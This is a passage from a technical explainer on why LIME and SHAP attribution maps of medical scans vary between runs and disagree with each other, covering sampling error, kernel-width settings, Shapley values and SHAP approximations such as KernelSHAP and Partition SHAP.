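# Unstable and conflicting LIME and SHAP explanations of medical images

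## What LIME and SHAP are asked to show on a medical scan

LIME and SHAP are methods for explaining the output of a trained machine-learning model. An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. For a classifier, LIME and SHAP each produce a coloured map of the image regions that one of these probabilities seems to depend on. Researchers lay these maps over X-rays and other scans to find out why a classifier flagged a patient. However, repeated runs on the same scan can colour different regions, the two methods can contradict each other, and either can highlight tissue that has no bearing on the diagnosis.

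### One X-ray, one probability, one map

A classifier might take a chest X-ray and return a probability of 0.87 for pneumonia. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) trained such a classifier, a 42-layer neural network, on hospital X-rays to choose among six labels, including pneumonia. They then ran LIME and SHAP on it.

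The network outputs a probability, such as that of pneumonia, without explaining it. A post-hoc explanation is one that a separate method produces afterwards. Here it is an attribution map (also called a heatmap or saliency map), which scores each pixel or region by its estimated contribution to one output. A positive score means that the region raised the probability of pneumonia, and a negative score means that the region lowered it.

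LIME, and often SHAP too, works with patches instead of single pixels. The scan is first divided into superpixels, which are groups of adjacent, similar pixels that are hidden or shown together. A mask is a list of ones and zeros, with one entry per superpixel. A 1 leaves the superpixel unchanged, and a 0 replaces it with a fill such as plain grey. If greying out a patch of the lower left lung drops the model's predicted probability from 0.87 to 0.40, the output depended on that patch. If the probability does not change, either the patch did not matter or another region carries the same information.

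A red patch on the map means that the classifier's output depends on those pixels, not that pneumonia is there. The two can differ because of how people train these classifiers. *SHAMSUL* (Alam, Hollmén and colleagues, 2023) applied LIME and SHAP to a classifier trained on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. A rule-based program had extracted the training labels from the text of the radiology reports. For pneumonia, it marked 4,576 images positive and 15,658 uncertain, and Alam and colleagues counted the uncertain ones as negative. Such labels apply to whole images, so they don't show where in the lung an infection lies, and they only roughly indicate whether the disease is present.

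A network can reach the right answer through a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. One example is a hospital's marker in the corner of the film. If the network relies on that marker, a correct LIME or SHAP map should highlight it.

### Why these two methods

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME runs the classifier on many copies of the image with randomly chosen superpixels masked, then fits a simple linear model, called the surrogate model, to its outputs. Each superpixel's score is its weight in the surrogate model.

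*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which scores each region by its Shapley value. This value, which comes from game theory, is the region's average effect on the output over all possible orders of revealing the regions.

Much of the appeal of LIME and SHAP is practical. LIME and the general-purpose version of SHAP need only the ability to run the classifier, so they work on any model without changes to it. *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues, 2023) ranked ten explanation tools by the stars users had given them on the code-sharing site GitHub, and SHAP and LIME had the most. Convenience seems to drive medical use as well. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine* (de Vries, Zwezerijnen and colleagues,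 2023) reviewed 75 studies of MR, CT and PET scans. About three quarters relied on post-hoc methods, which the review attributes to wide availability and plug-and-play use. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* attributes the repeated use of SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM in healthcare research to popularity rather than systematic comparison.

Researchers can easily skip checks on the maps. The review *Explainable AI in healthcare* describes a study that applied all three methods to a classifier for kidney CT images, using a dataset of 12,446 images. The researchers reported that the explanations could improve transparency and clinicians' acceptance, but gave no measurements of whether the maps were stable or faithful to the classifier.

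Sources disagree on how common LIME and SHAP are in medical imaging. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) calls Grad-CAM and LIME the most widely used methods. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection* treats Grad-CAM as the standard for medical images and associates SHAP and LIME mostly with tabular data. Among the 32 studies in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*, 21 used Grad-CAM or a related method and two used SHAP, which supports the second view, at least for volumetric scans. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found explanation methods in only 40 of 213 studies, most often Grad-CAM, SHAP and LIME.

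Comparisons often include two other methods, Grad-CAM and RISE. Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) makes a coarse map from gradients, which measure how strongly the score for a label responds to small changes in the network's last convolutional layer. RISE (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) averages many random masks, weighting each by the probability that the classifier returned for the masked image. Neither can replace LIME or SHAP in an experiment. For example, Grad-CAM draws no random masks, so finding that its maps repeat exactly would not show whether LIME's do.

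### Five properties that come apart

People call a map "reliable" or "good" in at least five senses, and each calls for a different comparison.

| Property | What one compares | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Run-to-run stability | Maps from repeated runs of one method | Image, classifier and settings |
| Input stability | Maps before and after a slight change to the image | Classifier, settings and prediction |
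| Agreement | Maps from two explanation methods | Image, classifier and prediction |
| Faithfulness | The map and what the classifier actually relies on | – |
| Plausibility | The map and what a medical expert considers relevant | – |

A program that ignored the classifier and painted the same red patch over every patient's lower lungs would be perfectly stable, both between runs and when the input changes. A radiologist might even find the map plausible on scans where the infection lies in that area. The map would still be useless, because it would look the same for any classifier.

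Comparing repeated runs can reveal an error but can't confirm that an explanation is correct. If two LIME runs with identical settings give the same superpixel a large positive score and a large negative one, at least one of them misdescribes the classifier. If ten runs match, they may all contain the same error.

Ribeiro and colleagues gave the classic example of a faithful map that looks wrong. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow, and LIME's map highlighted the snow. An expert on wolves would have marked that map as a failure, even though it correctly showed what the classifier was using. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the classifier before they saw the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who named snow as a possible cue rose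 from 12 to 25.

In the reverse case, the pneumonia classifier depends on the corner marker, but the map colours a cloudy patch of lung. A radiologist who sees this map would trust the output more. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review written for radiologists, calls this arguably the more worrying mismatch, because nobody can tell such a map from a faithful one by looking at it.

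Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness. They write about language software, but their reasoning also applies to scans because it does not depend on the kind of input. People who need an explanation do not already know what the model relied on, so they can only judge whether the explanation looks convincing. Labels that experts draw in advance have the same defect, because they record what the model ought to use, which may differ from what it does use. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises cars in photographs partly by the road beneath them. Scoring its explanation against a box around the car would penalise a map that correctly includes the road.

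Explanations can also help users perform better without being true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust predictions that came with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions even though every explanation was false.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful requires checking it against the classifier. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels, highest-scoring first, and record how fast the predicted probability falls. A steep fall suggests that the map is faithful, but the fill that replaces the deleted pixels can also affect the output. Another test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Ribeiro and colleagues trained simple text classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of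 those words on average. This is good evidence for LIME on short lists of words, but it does not establish much about LIME's explanations of a deep network that classifies chest X-rays.

An explanation that changes between similar inputs can still be faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg note that researchers often treat a method as unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. This test assumes that the model reaches both outputs in a similar way, which is perhaps usually true. But if a little noise makes a classifier switch from using the lung to using the marker while the probability stays at 0.87, a faithful map will change too.

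Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. 21 of them had often encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. 24 said that raw scores from different methods are not directly comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model and SHAP returns Shapley values. They instead compared which features ranked highest, in what order and with which sign. Agreement on those points is reassuring only if the methods do not share a flaw. For example, if two methods both grey out regions of an image, both can pick up the classifier's response to grey.

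### Measures

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose a radiologist outlines 400 pixels and the map highlights 600, of which 200 fall inside the outline. Together the regions cover 800 pixels, so the IoU is 200/800, or 0.25. A map that highlighted 1,600 pixels, including the entire outlined area, would also score 0.25, so IoU alone does not show whether a highlight is misplaced or too large. IoU also depends on the cut-off, the score a pixel must reach to count as highlighted. *LEMON* (2026) introduces a newer explanation method and compares its maps with ellipses that radiologists drew on chest X-rays. It computes IoU at a range of cut-offs and averages the results.

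Measuring the share of top pixels that two explanations have in common requires no outlines. Krishna and colleagues take the *k* highest-scoring features of each explanation, ignoring sign, and divide the number that appear in both lists by *k*. If LIME and SHAP each name five superpixels and three are the same, the share is 3/5, or 0.6. Rafferty and colleagues apply the idea to the top *n*% of pixels. Two maps with random scores would by chance share about a tenth of their top 10% and about half of their top 50%, so only small values of *n* are informative.

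Kendall's tau compares whole rankings. It is the number of pairs of regions that both maps put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If one map ranks four regions A, B, C, D and another ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs match and one (B and C) is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for fully reversed ones.

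Kendall's W, a related measure for more than two rankings, runs from 0 to 1. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) reports a high average W of 0.889 for LIME over ten runs on each of 100 images, counting only the ten superpixels with the largest average scores. But the superpixels stayed fixed and only the random masks changed, so this figure excludes variation from dividing the image differently.

Each of these metrics can measure several properties, depending on its inputs. IoU measures run-to-run stability when it compares two LIME runs, agreement when it compares a LIME map with a SHAP map, and plausibility when it compares a LIME map with a radiologist's outline. None of these comparisons measures faithfulness.

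Researchers usually grade the classifier by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Suppose two patients with pneumonia get scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three without it get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The patient with pneumonia scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

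The same calculation can be used to grade a map, with pixels as the cases and the radiologist's outline as the correct answer, but the score can be high even when the map is poor. Suppose a scan has 10,000 pixels, 200 of them inside the outline, and a map gives its highest scores to 500 pixels outside the outline and its next highest to the 200 inside. Each pixel inside the outline still scores higher than 9,300 of the 9,800 outside it, so the AUROC is 0.95. Yet the map's top 200 pixels have an IoU of zero with the outline, because they all lie outside it.

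## How LIME makes a map, and why repeated runs differ

LIME estimates each region's contribution from a random sample of masked images. A second run hides different regions, so its estimates differ somewhat. How much they differ depends on the classifier, the number of masked images and a few easily overlooked settings, one of which probably explains why published measurements of LIME's stability conflict.

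### From scan to map

The standard implementation of LIME is a Python package by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, first author on the LIME paper. The details below are the defaults in version 0.2.0.1, taken from the code on uithub, a site that mirrors software repositories. The package's official documentation lists the same values for the main settings.

The package first divides the scan into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour (or brightness, on an X-ray). Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, averaged about 60 superpixels per photograph. A number called a seed fixes quickshift's random choices, and the package picks a new seed for each run unless the user sets one, so the superpixel boundaries can change between runs. *LIMEcraft* (2021) warns that noise in the image can also change them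 greatly.

Next, the package draws 1,000 masks. The first hides nothing. In the others, each superpixel has an independent 50% chance of being hidden, so a typical mask hides about half of the scan. By default, the package fills each hidden superpixel with its own average colour. It then runs the classifier on all 1,000 images and records the probability of the label being explained, such as pneumonia.

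Images that keep more of the original scan count for more. The weight of an image with mask *z* is

π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*z*)² / 2σ²)

where *D*(*z*) is the distance between the masked image and the original. The kernel width, σ, controls how quickly the weight falls with distance, and its default value is 0.25. By default, the package uses cosine distance, which it calculates from the ones and zeros of the mask and not from the pixels. If a mask leaves a share *p* of the superpixels visible, then *D* = 1 − √*p*. The weight therefore depends only on how many superpixels a mask hides, as Garreau and Mardaoui point out, and not on which ones.

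The package then fits the surrogate model. Ribeiro and colleagues describe the aim in general terms: find the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). Here *L* measures how badly *g* matches the classifier *f* near the original image, and Ω measures how complex *g* is. In the package, this becomes ridge regression, which chooses an intercept *b* and one coefficient *w*ⱼ per superpixel to minimise

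Σᵢ πᵢ (*y*ᵢ − *b* − Σⱼ *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ²

The classifier's probability for masked image *i* is *y*ᵢ, and *z*ᵢⱼ is 1 if superpixel *j* is visible in that image and 0 if not. The first sum is larger when the surrogate model's predictions are further from these probabilities. The second is a penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero, and its strength, λ, is 1 by default.

Finally, the display function highlights the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

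### What a coefficient estimates

Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the coefficients settle on fixed values as the number of masks grows. Their bound on how many masks are enough is too large to be a practical guide. It increases with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and, at the default width, includes a factor of e⁶⁴, or about 6 × 10²⁷.

If all masks count equally, a region's true coefficient is the average probability when the region is visible minus the average when it is hidden, with all other regions shown or hidden at random.

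Suppose a pneumonia classifier returns a probability of 0.8 if two patches of the lower left lung, A and B, are both visible, and 0 otherwise. Greying out A on the full scan would reduce the probability by 0.8. But B is greyed out in half of LIME's masked images, and in those A makes no difference. The true coefficients of A and B are therefore only 0.4 each.

This dilution grows with the number of regions the classifier needs. Garreau and Mardaoui show that if a classifier returns 1 only when *p* particular superpixels are all visible, each of them gets a coefficient of about 1/2^(*p*−1), which is 1/2 for two superpixels and 1/128 for eight.

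### Sampling error

The classifier in this example always gives the same output for the same image. Random masks still affect LIME's result because a linear model can't reproduce the classifier's behaviour exactly. The best linear fit starts at −0.2 and adds 0.4 for each of A and B that is visible. It predicts 0.6 when both are visible, 0.2 when one is and −0.2 when neither is. The classifier returns 0.8, 0 and 0 in those cases, so each prediction is off by 0.2.

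Each run uses a different set of masks, so these errors vary between runs, and by chance some of the error ends up in the coefficients. With *n* masks and residual standard deviation *s* (the typical size of the prediction error), a coefficient's standard error is roughly 2*s*/√*n*, ignoring the weights. For *s* = 0.2 and *n* = 1,000, that is about 0.013. On a scan with 60 superpixels, the default weights increase the standard error by only about 2%.

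An error of 0.013 hardly matters for A and B, whose coefficients are 0.4, but it can change the order of regions with small, similar effects. Suppose region C adds 0.05 to the probability whenever it is visible, and region D adds 0.04. The standard error of the difference between their coefficients is √2 × 0.013, or about 0.018, which is larger than the true difference of 0.01. D will rank above C in about 29% of runs, so two runs will put them in different orders about 41% of the time (2 × 0.29 × 0.71).

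If a classifier's output were exactly linear in the visible superpixels, LIME's fit would leave no residual and repeated runs would give almost the same result. Garreau and Mardaoui tested this by running LIME five times on a linear model with an image of a handwritten digit, and the coefficients matched their theoretical predictions.

Sampling error probably most affects findings that spread over many superpixels. For the earlier classifier that returns 1 only when eight superpixels are all visible, each of the eight has a true coefficient of about 0.008, with a standard error of about 0.004 for 1,000 masks. Among 50 irrelevant superpixels, about one would have a coefficient that high by chance. Real classifiers are unlikely to be so strict, but a faint haze across both lungs may be closer to this case than a single dense nodule is.

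Drawing more masks makes repeated runs agree more closely, but halving the standard error takes four times as many masks. Reducing the rate at which C and D swap from 29% to 5% would take about 8,700 masks. That is practical for a single scan. In *Inpainting Insights*, default LIME took about 4.4 seconds per image on one graphics processor, so 8,700 masks might take 40 seconds.

Fixing the random seed makes a run repeatable but not more accurate, because the package draws the same 1,000 masks and makes the same error each time. The package's `random_seed` argument is easy to confuse with `random_state`, but it fixes only the superpixels, while `random_state` also controls the masks.

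### How a small error moves a highlight

A tiny change in LIME's coefficients can make an obvious difference to the map. Suppose C and D rank fifth and sixth on a chest X-ray. In most runs the map highlights C, but in about 29% it highlights D instead, which might be in the other lung. The two coefficients may have moved by only a hundredth or two, but a radiologist would see one highlight vanish and another appear elsewhere.

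The standard display does not show that fifth place was close, because it marks each region as either in or out. But the package keeps all the coefficients, so a user can colour every superpixel by its value. C and D would then have nearly the same pale shade in every run.

The Jaccard index measures how much two such selections overlap. It is the number of regions on both lists divided by the number on at least one, the same ratio as IoU but with regions counted instead of area. Two top-five lists that differ in one region share four regions out of six in total, so their Jaccard index is 0.67.

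### The kernel-width problem

Some measured differences are too large to come from ordinary sampling error. In *GLIME*, Tan, Tian and Li (2023) used LIME to explain one photograph twice, with different seeds and 16,384 masks each time. For *s* = 0.2, the standard error with that many masks would be only about 0.003, yet the Jaccard index of the two explanations was below 0.4.

They also ran LIME with ten seeds on each of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images, keeping the superpixels fixed. Even with more than 2,000 masks, the Jaccard index for the top 20 superpixels was only about 0.4, which means that two runs shared about 11 of their 20. If an image has 60 superpixels, two random selections of 20 would share about 7.

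Tan and colleagues trace the problem to the weights. They used Euclidean distance, which for two masks is the square root of the number of superpixels on which they differ. Unlike cosine distance, it can exceed 1, so a kernel width of 0.25 is extremely narrow. The table shows the package's kernel applied at that width to a scan with 20 superpixels.

| Superpixels hidden, out of 20 | Weight with cosine distance | Weight with Euclidean distance |
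|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.0003 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10 | 0.50 | 2 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| 15 | 0.14 | 8 × 10⁻⁵³ |

About 99% of random masks hide between 5 and 15 of the 20 superpixels, so with Euclidean distance nearly all of them get almost no weight. Excluding the original image, 16,384 masks would have an expected total weight of about 0.02, while the penalty has a strength of 1. The penalty therefore dominates the fit and pushes every coefficient close to zero.

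The display still picks the five superpixels with the top coefficients, but their ranking now depends almost entirely on the few masks that happened to hide the fewest superpixels. If the probability fell in one of those images, every superpixel hidden in it rises to the top of the ranking, whether or not that superpixel caused the fall. Another seed produces different lightly masked images and therefore a different map.

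The experiments support most of this diagnosis. At a width of 0.25, LIME became more stable when Tan and colleagues gave all masks the same weight. The surrogate model also explained almost none of the variation in the classifier's outputs, as expected if its coefficients were near zero. But removing the penalty while keeping the weights helped only a little, so the penalty is only part of the problem. The weights are also so extreme that too few masks influence the fit to determine the coefficients reliably.

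### Which versions of LIME have this problem

The standard package gives different weights by default because its code uses cosine distance. An image with half of its superpixels hidden has *D* = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29, and a weight of about 0.50, so the 1,000 masks have a total weight of around 500. For each coefficient, the data contribute roughly a quarter of that total, or 125, compared with 1 for the penalty, so the penalty shrinks the coefficients by less than 1%. Garreau and Mardaoui also treat the penalty as negligible at the default settings.

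Tan and colleagues call 0.25 the default width, which is correct, but they changed the distance that goes with it. They explain in an appendix that they chose Euclidean distance because the original LIME paper recommends it for images. (Their formula also leaves out the 2 in the package's kernel, which makes the weights smaller still, but they are negligible either way.)

Ribeiro and colleagues suggested Euclidean distance for images as part of a different procedure. They drew the number of visible superpixels at random, which should make lightly masked images far more common than coin flips do, and fitted the final coefficients by least squares, without a ridge penalty. They expected the weights to make LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise". The unstable version combines the paper's distance with the package's width, coin flips and penalty, and its weights make LIME less robust to that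 noise.

*GLIME*'s diagnosis therefore applies when someone switches the standard package to Euclidean distance and leaves the width at 0.25. It does not apply to the default settings, which are still subject to ordinary sampling error.

Other software uses different values. DIANNA's *Source code for lime_image*, part of an explanation library built around the standard package, sets the default width to 25. At that width, every mask on a scan with 60 superpixels has a weight above 0.95 with either distance, so closeness to the original hardly matters. A separate implementation from the DEEL project uses Euclidean distance with a width of 45. According to its documentation, a width poorly matched to the input size can send all the weights close to zero. The DEEL implementation also draws only 150 masks by default, which for *s* = 0.2 and equal weights would give a standard error of about 0.033,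 more than twice that of the standard package.

The width also affects what LIME measures. With a narrow kernel, it measures how the classifier responds when little of the scan is missing, and with a wide one, how it responds when half the scan is hidden. According to the documentation of ELI5, a library with its own version of LIME for text and other data, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. Two studies that both report using LIME may therefore get different maps even if neither has much sampling error.

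### A much more stable result

*Inpainting Insights*, published in July 2026, reported a mean Kendall's W of 0.889, which indicates far better run-to-run stability. It used the LIME package's default settings to explain the top prediction of InceptionV3, a widely used image classifier, for each of 100 random ImageNet photographs.

Kendall's W is based on the sum of each region's ranks over all runs. If ten runs rank ten regions identically, the sums are 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 100. If the rankings are unrelated, all the sums tend to be near 55. With *m* runs and *k* regions,

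W = 12*S* / (*m*²(*k*³ − *k*))

where *S* is the sum of the squared differences between the rank sums and their mean. With ten runs, random rankings give an average W of 0.1. LIME's mean corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.88 between pairs of runs, and the standard deviation of W across photographs was 0.080.

The distance setting most likely explains why the results differ from those in *GLIME*. At the package's defaults, most masks have substantial weight, so the fit uses nearly all of the sample. The two experiments also used different classifiers, which may explain part of the difference.

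They also measured different things. Kendall's W covered only ten regions already known to be strong on average, so it did not reflect weaker regions entering the top ten in individual runs. The Jaccard index for the top 20 falls whenever one region replaces another in that set, even if their coefficients are nearly equal.

*GLIME* also tested a variant that kept each superpixel with a probability of 0.51 and gave all masks equal weight, which is close to LIME with a very wide kernel. With 1,024 masks, its Jaccard index for the top 20 regions averaged 0.66, or about 16 regions in common. That is much better than 11, but about four of the 20 still changed between runs. The choice of measure matters because W can be high for the strongest regions even when that many regions change further down the list.

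Both experiments used everyday photographs. The calculation of the weights also applies to medical scans, because it depends on the number of hidden superpixels and not on the image. However, W depends on how the classifier responds to masked images and on how many regions have similar coefficients, so the value of 0.889 does not apply to scans. To measure W for a particular chest X-ray classifier, a researcher can run LIME ten times on each scan in a set, using a different seed each time, and compare the coefficients as well as the highlights.

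## How SHAP makes a map, and why its versions differ

SHAP is based on the Shapley value, an exact definition of a region's contribution. Calculating this value exactly for a detailed image would take far too long, so software approximates it, and several approximation methods are called SHAP. Some give different maps from one run to the next, as LIME does. Others give almost the same map each time, but that map depends on rectangles or reference images that the user may not have considered.

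### The Shapley value

A region's effect on the output depends on what is already visible, which is why the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders of revealing the regions. For a scan with *M* regions, the Shapley value of region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum covers every set *S* of regions that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of regions in *S*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in *S* come before *i*. The term *v*(*S*) is the classifier's output when only the regions in *S* are visible, so the second bracket is the change in output from also revealing *i*.

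Suppose an X-ray has two opacities, A and B (pale patches that can be a sign of infection), and a side marker, C (a letter that shows which side is left or right). The classifier outputs 0.7 if A or B is visible, plus 0.3 if C is visible. Each of the three regions can be shown or hidden, so there are eight possible masks.

| A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
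| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |

Revealing A adds 0.7 if B is still hidden and nothing if B is already visible. A comes before B in three of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value is 0.35. By symmetry, B's value is also 0.35. C adds 0.3 in every order, so its value is 0.30.

The formula gives the same result. For A, the weights are 1/3 when nothing else is visible, 1/6 when only B is, 1/6 when only C is, and 1/3 when both are. The corresponding changes are 0.7, 0, 0.7 and 0, so A's value is 0.7/3 + 0.7/6 = 0.35. LIME weights the masks differently, so its coefficients may differ from these values.

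The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that the Shapley value is the only formula with four properties. The values add up to the difference between the output for the full scan and the output with everything hidden, which here is 1.0. Regions with the same effect in every situation, like A and B, get the same value. A region that never changes the output gets zero. If a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, its Shapley values are the sums of theirs. Lundberg and Lee reached the same formula from a different list of properties. Their list includes consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a region contributes at least as much in every situation, the region's value can't fall.

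### What the theorem leaves open

This uniqueness, often given as a reason to prefer SHAP, applies only once *v* is fixed. Lundberg and Lee state their theorem "for a given simplified input mapping", meaning a fixed rule for turning a mask back into an image. Someone has to choose the region boundaries and what replaces a hidden region.

Both decisions change the SHAP values in the example. If A and B fall within one superpixel, that superpixel gets 0.70. If the software cuts the two opacities into four patches, any one of which is enough for the classifier, each patch gets 0.175, and the marker, C, has the highest value on the scan. If the fill is a light blur that leaves the marker legible, hiding C doesn't change the classifier's output, so C gets 0. The classifier is the same in all these cases, and each set of values satisfies the four properties for its own *v*.

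Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that pixels can't get credit if they already match a fixed fill. This could matter on a chest X-ray, where air that has leaked around a collapsed lung looks almost black. With a black fill, hiding that area barely changes the image, so the area gets little credit even if the classifier relies on its darkness.

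Lundberg and Lee originally defined *v* as the model's average output over all inputs that agree with the visible part, so the hidden part needed no fill. For an X-ray, computing this average would require knowing every plausible way to complete a partly hidden chest. They therefore suggested two simplifications. The first fills the hidden part from other images at random, which assumes that the hidden and visible parts are unrelated. The second fills it with a single average value, which also assumes that the model is linear. Neither assumption is realistic for a deep network that reads scans, because the network is not linear and the appearance of one lung helps predict that of the other.

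The original definition has a drawback too, because it can give credit to features the model doesn't use. Chen and colleagues describe a model that predicted mortality without using body mass index. Body mass index still got a high value because it correlates with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model did use. A region of a scan could likewise get credit for predicting the contents of another region.

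### Four approximations

Exact SHAP values require the model's output for all 2^*M* masks, which is about a million masks for 20 regions and 1.15 × 10¹⁸ for 60. A computer classifying 1,000 images per second would need about 37 million years for the 60-region scan.

Chen and colleagues counted 24 algorithms for estimating Shapley values. The table covers four that work on images. Two of them compare the scan with reference images, usually other scans from the training data.

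| Version | What is random | What the user chooses | What the map looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP | The sample of masks | Regions, fill, number of masks | Superpixels, each in one colour |
| Partition SHAP | Almost nothing | Fill, number of masked images | Rectangles of various sizes |
| DeepSHAP | The reference images, if sampled | Reference images | Individual pixels |
| GradientSHAP | Reference images, blending, any added noise | Reference images, number of samples | Individual pixels |

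### KernelSHAP and its sampling error

KernelSHAP fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on masked images, much as LIME does, but it chooses the weights so that the coefficients are Shapley values. A mask that leaves *k* of *M* regions visible has the weight

π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of different masks with *k* visible regions. The weight is infinite for the full scan and for the fully hidden one, so KernelSHAP instead forces the linear model to match those two outputs exactly. On a scan with 60 regions, the masks that show or hide just one region hold about 22% of the remaining weight.

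Lundberg and Lee proved that a fit to all the masks gives the exact Shapley values. In the three-region example, the six masks that hide one or two regions each have a weight of 1/3, and the fit gives the regions values of 0.35, 0.35 and 0.30.

A fit to only some of the masks can divide credit wrongly. Suppose a run draws four masks: A alone, C alone, A with B, and A with C. B is never visible without A, so the fit gives A the full 0.70 and B nothing. A run that draws the same masks with A and B swapped does the reverse. Real runs use far more masks but have the same weakness. When either of two regions is enough for the classifier, only masks that show one without the other reveal how to divide the credit between them.

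Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured the sampling error. They ran KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction of a model trained on census data and compared the results with near-exact values. Almost all of the error was variance between runs rather than consistent bias. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of masks, the same rate as for LIME. All their datasets were tabular, but the rate should also hold for scans because it comes from averaging over random masks. The size of the error depends on the classifier and the image.

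They also found an improvement that takes little extra computation. Paired sampling follows each mask with its opposite, which shows what the first hid. Without it, KernelSHAP needed about nine times as many samples on average to reach the same accuracy. In the three-region example, any two such pairs recover the exact values, whereas the four unpaired masks above gave B no credit.

Covert and Lee noted that KernelSHAP comes with no guidance on how many masks to use, and proposed a stopping rule. The program keeps drawing masks until the largest standard deviation is below a small fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest Shapley values. If the example scan also had irrelevant regions with a value of 0, the gap would be 0.35, and sampling would stop once every standard deviation was below 0.0035. The program can estimate these standard deviations while it samples, so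 a map could include error bars with little extra computation.

More recent work mostly refines the sampling. *Shapley Values* (2025), a study of paired sampling, shows that if regions' effects add up, KernelSHAP is exact once the sampled masks are varied enough to determine the coefficients. It also tracks the error on a small example where the effects don't just add up. *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement* (2026) describes a method that never draws the same mask twice. The method was about as accurate as an improved KernelSHAP in the R package shapr. It also estimates the uncertainty of each value, which falls to zero once the sample includes every mask.

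*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) derives how many masks are enough for the leading part of the error to outweigh the rest. For an image with *n* regions, this is on the order of *n* log⁴ *n* for KernelSHAP and *n* log² *n* for LeverageSHAP, a newer method that draws masks with different probabilities. These bounds leave out constant factors, so they don't give the number of masks needed for a particular chest X-ray. For scale, Lundberg and Lee used 50,000 samples to explain small images of handwritten digits.

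### Partition SHAP and its rectangles

The documentation for SHAP's official Python package shows that the package's general-purpose explainer uses Partition SHAP for images by default. This version cuts the image in two, then cuts each half in two, and so on. The cuts run parallel to the image's edges regardless of its contents, so one can pass through a tumour.

Partition SHAP then computes Owen values, a variant of Shapley values in which players belong to groups and all the members of a group must enter one after another. In the three-region example this changes nothing, whichever two regions share a group. But suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 if at least one of three opacities is visible, and 0 otherwise. The Shapley value of each opacity is 0.30, because each comes first in a third of the orders. If the first cut leaves two opacities in the left half of the scan and one in the right,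 the right half comes first in half of the allowed orders, so the opacity there gets 0.45 and the other two get 0.225 each. KernelSHAP with unlimited masks and Partition SHAP with unlimited time would therefore give different maps of the same prediction, and the opacity on the right would be brightest on the second map only because of where the cut was made.

According to the documentation, the computation SHAP's Partition explainer needs for an exact result grows with the square of the number of features instead of exponentially. That is still too much if each pixel is a feature, because a 256 × 256 scan has 65,536 pixels, and the square of that is about 4.3 billion. Users therefore limit the number of masked images, to 500 in the documentation's example. Dividing a scan evenly into 16 rectangles takes about 170 masked images, and dividing it into 32 takes about 680, so an even division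 with a limit of 500 gives little more than a 4 × 4 grid. The package instead divides the scan more finely where the output changes most and leaves large, uniform rectangles elsewhere.

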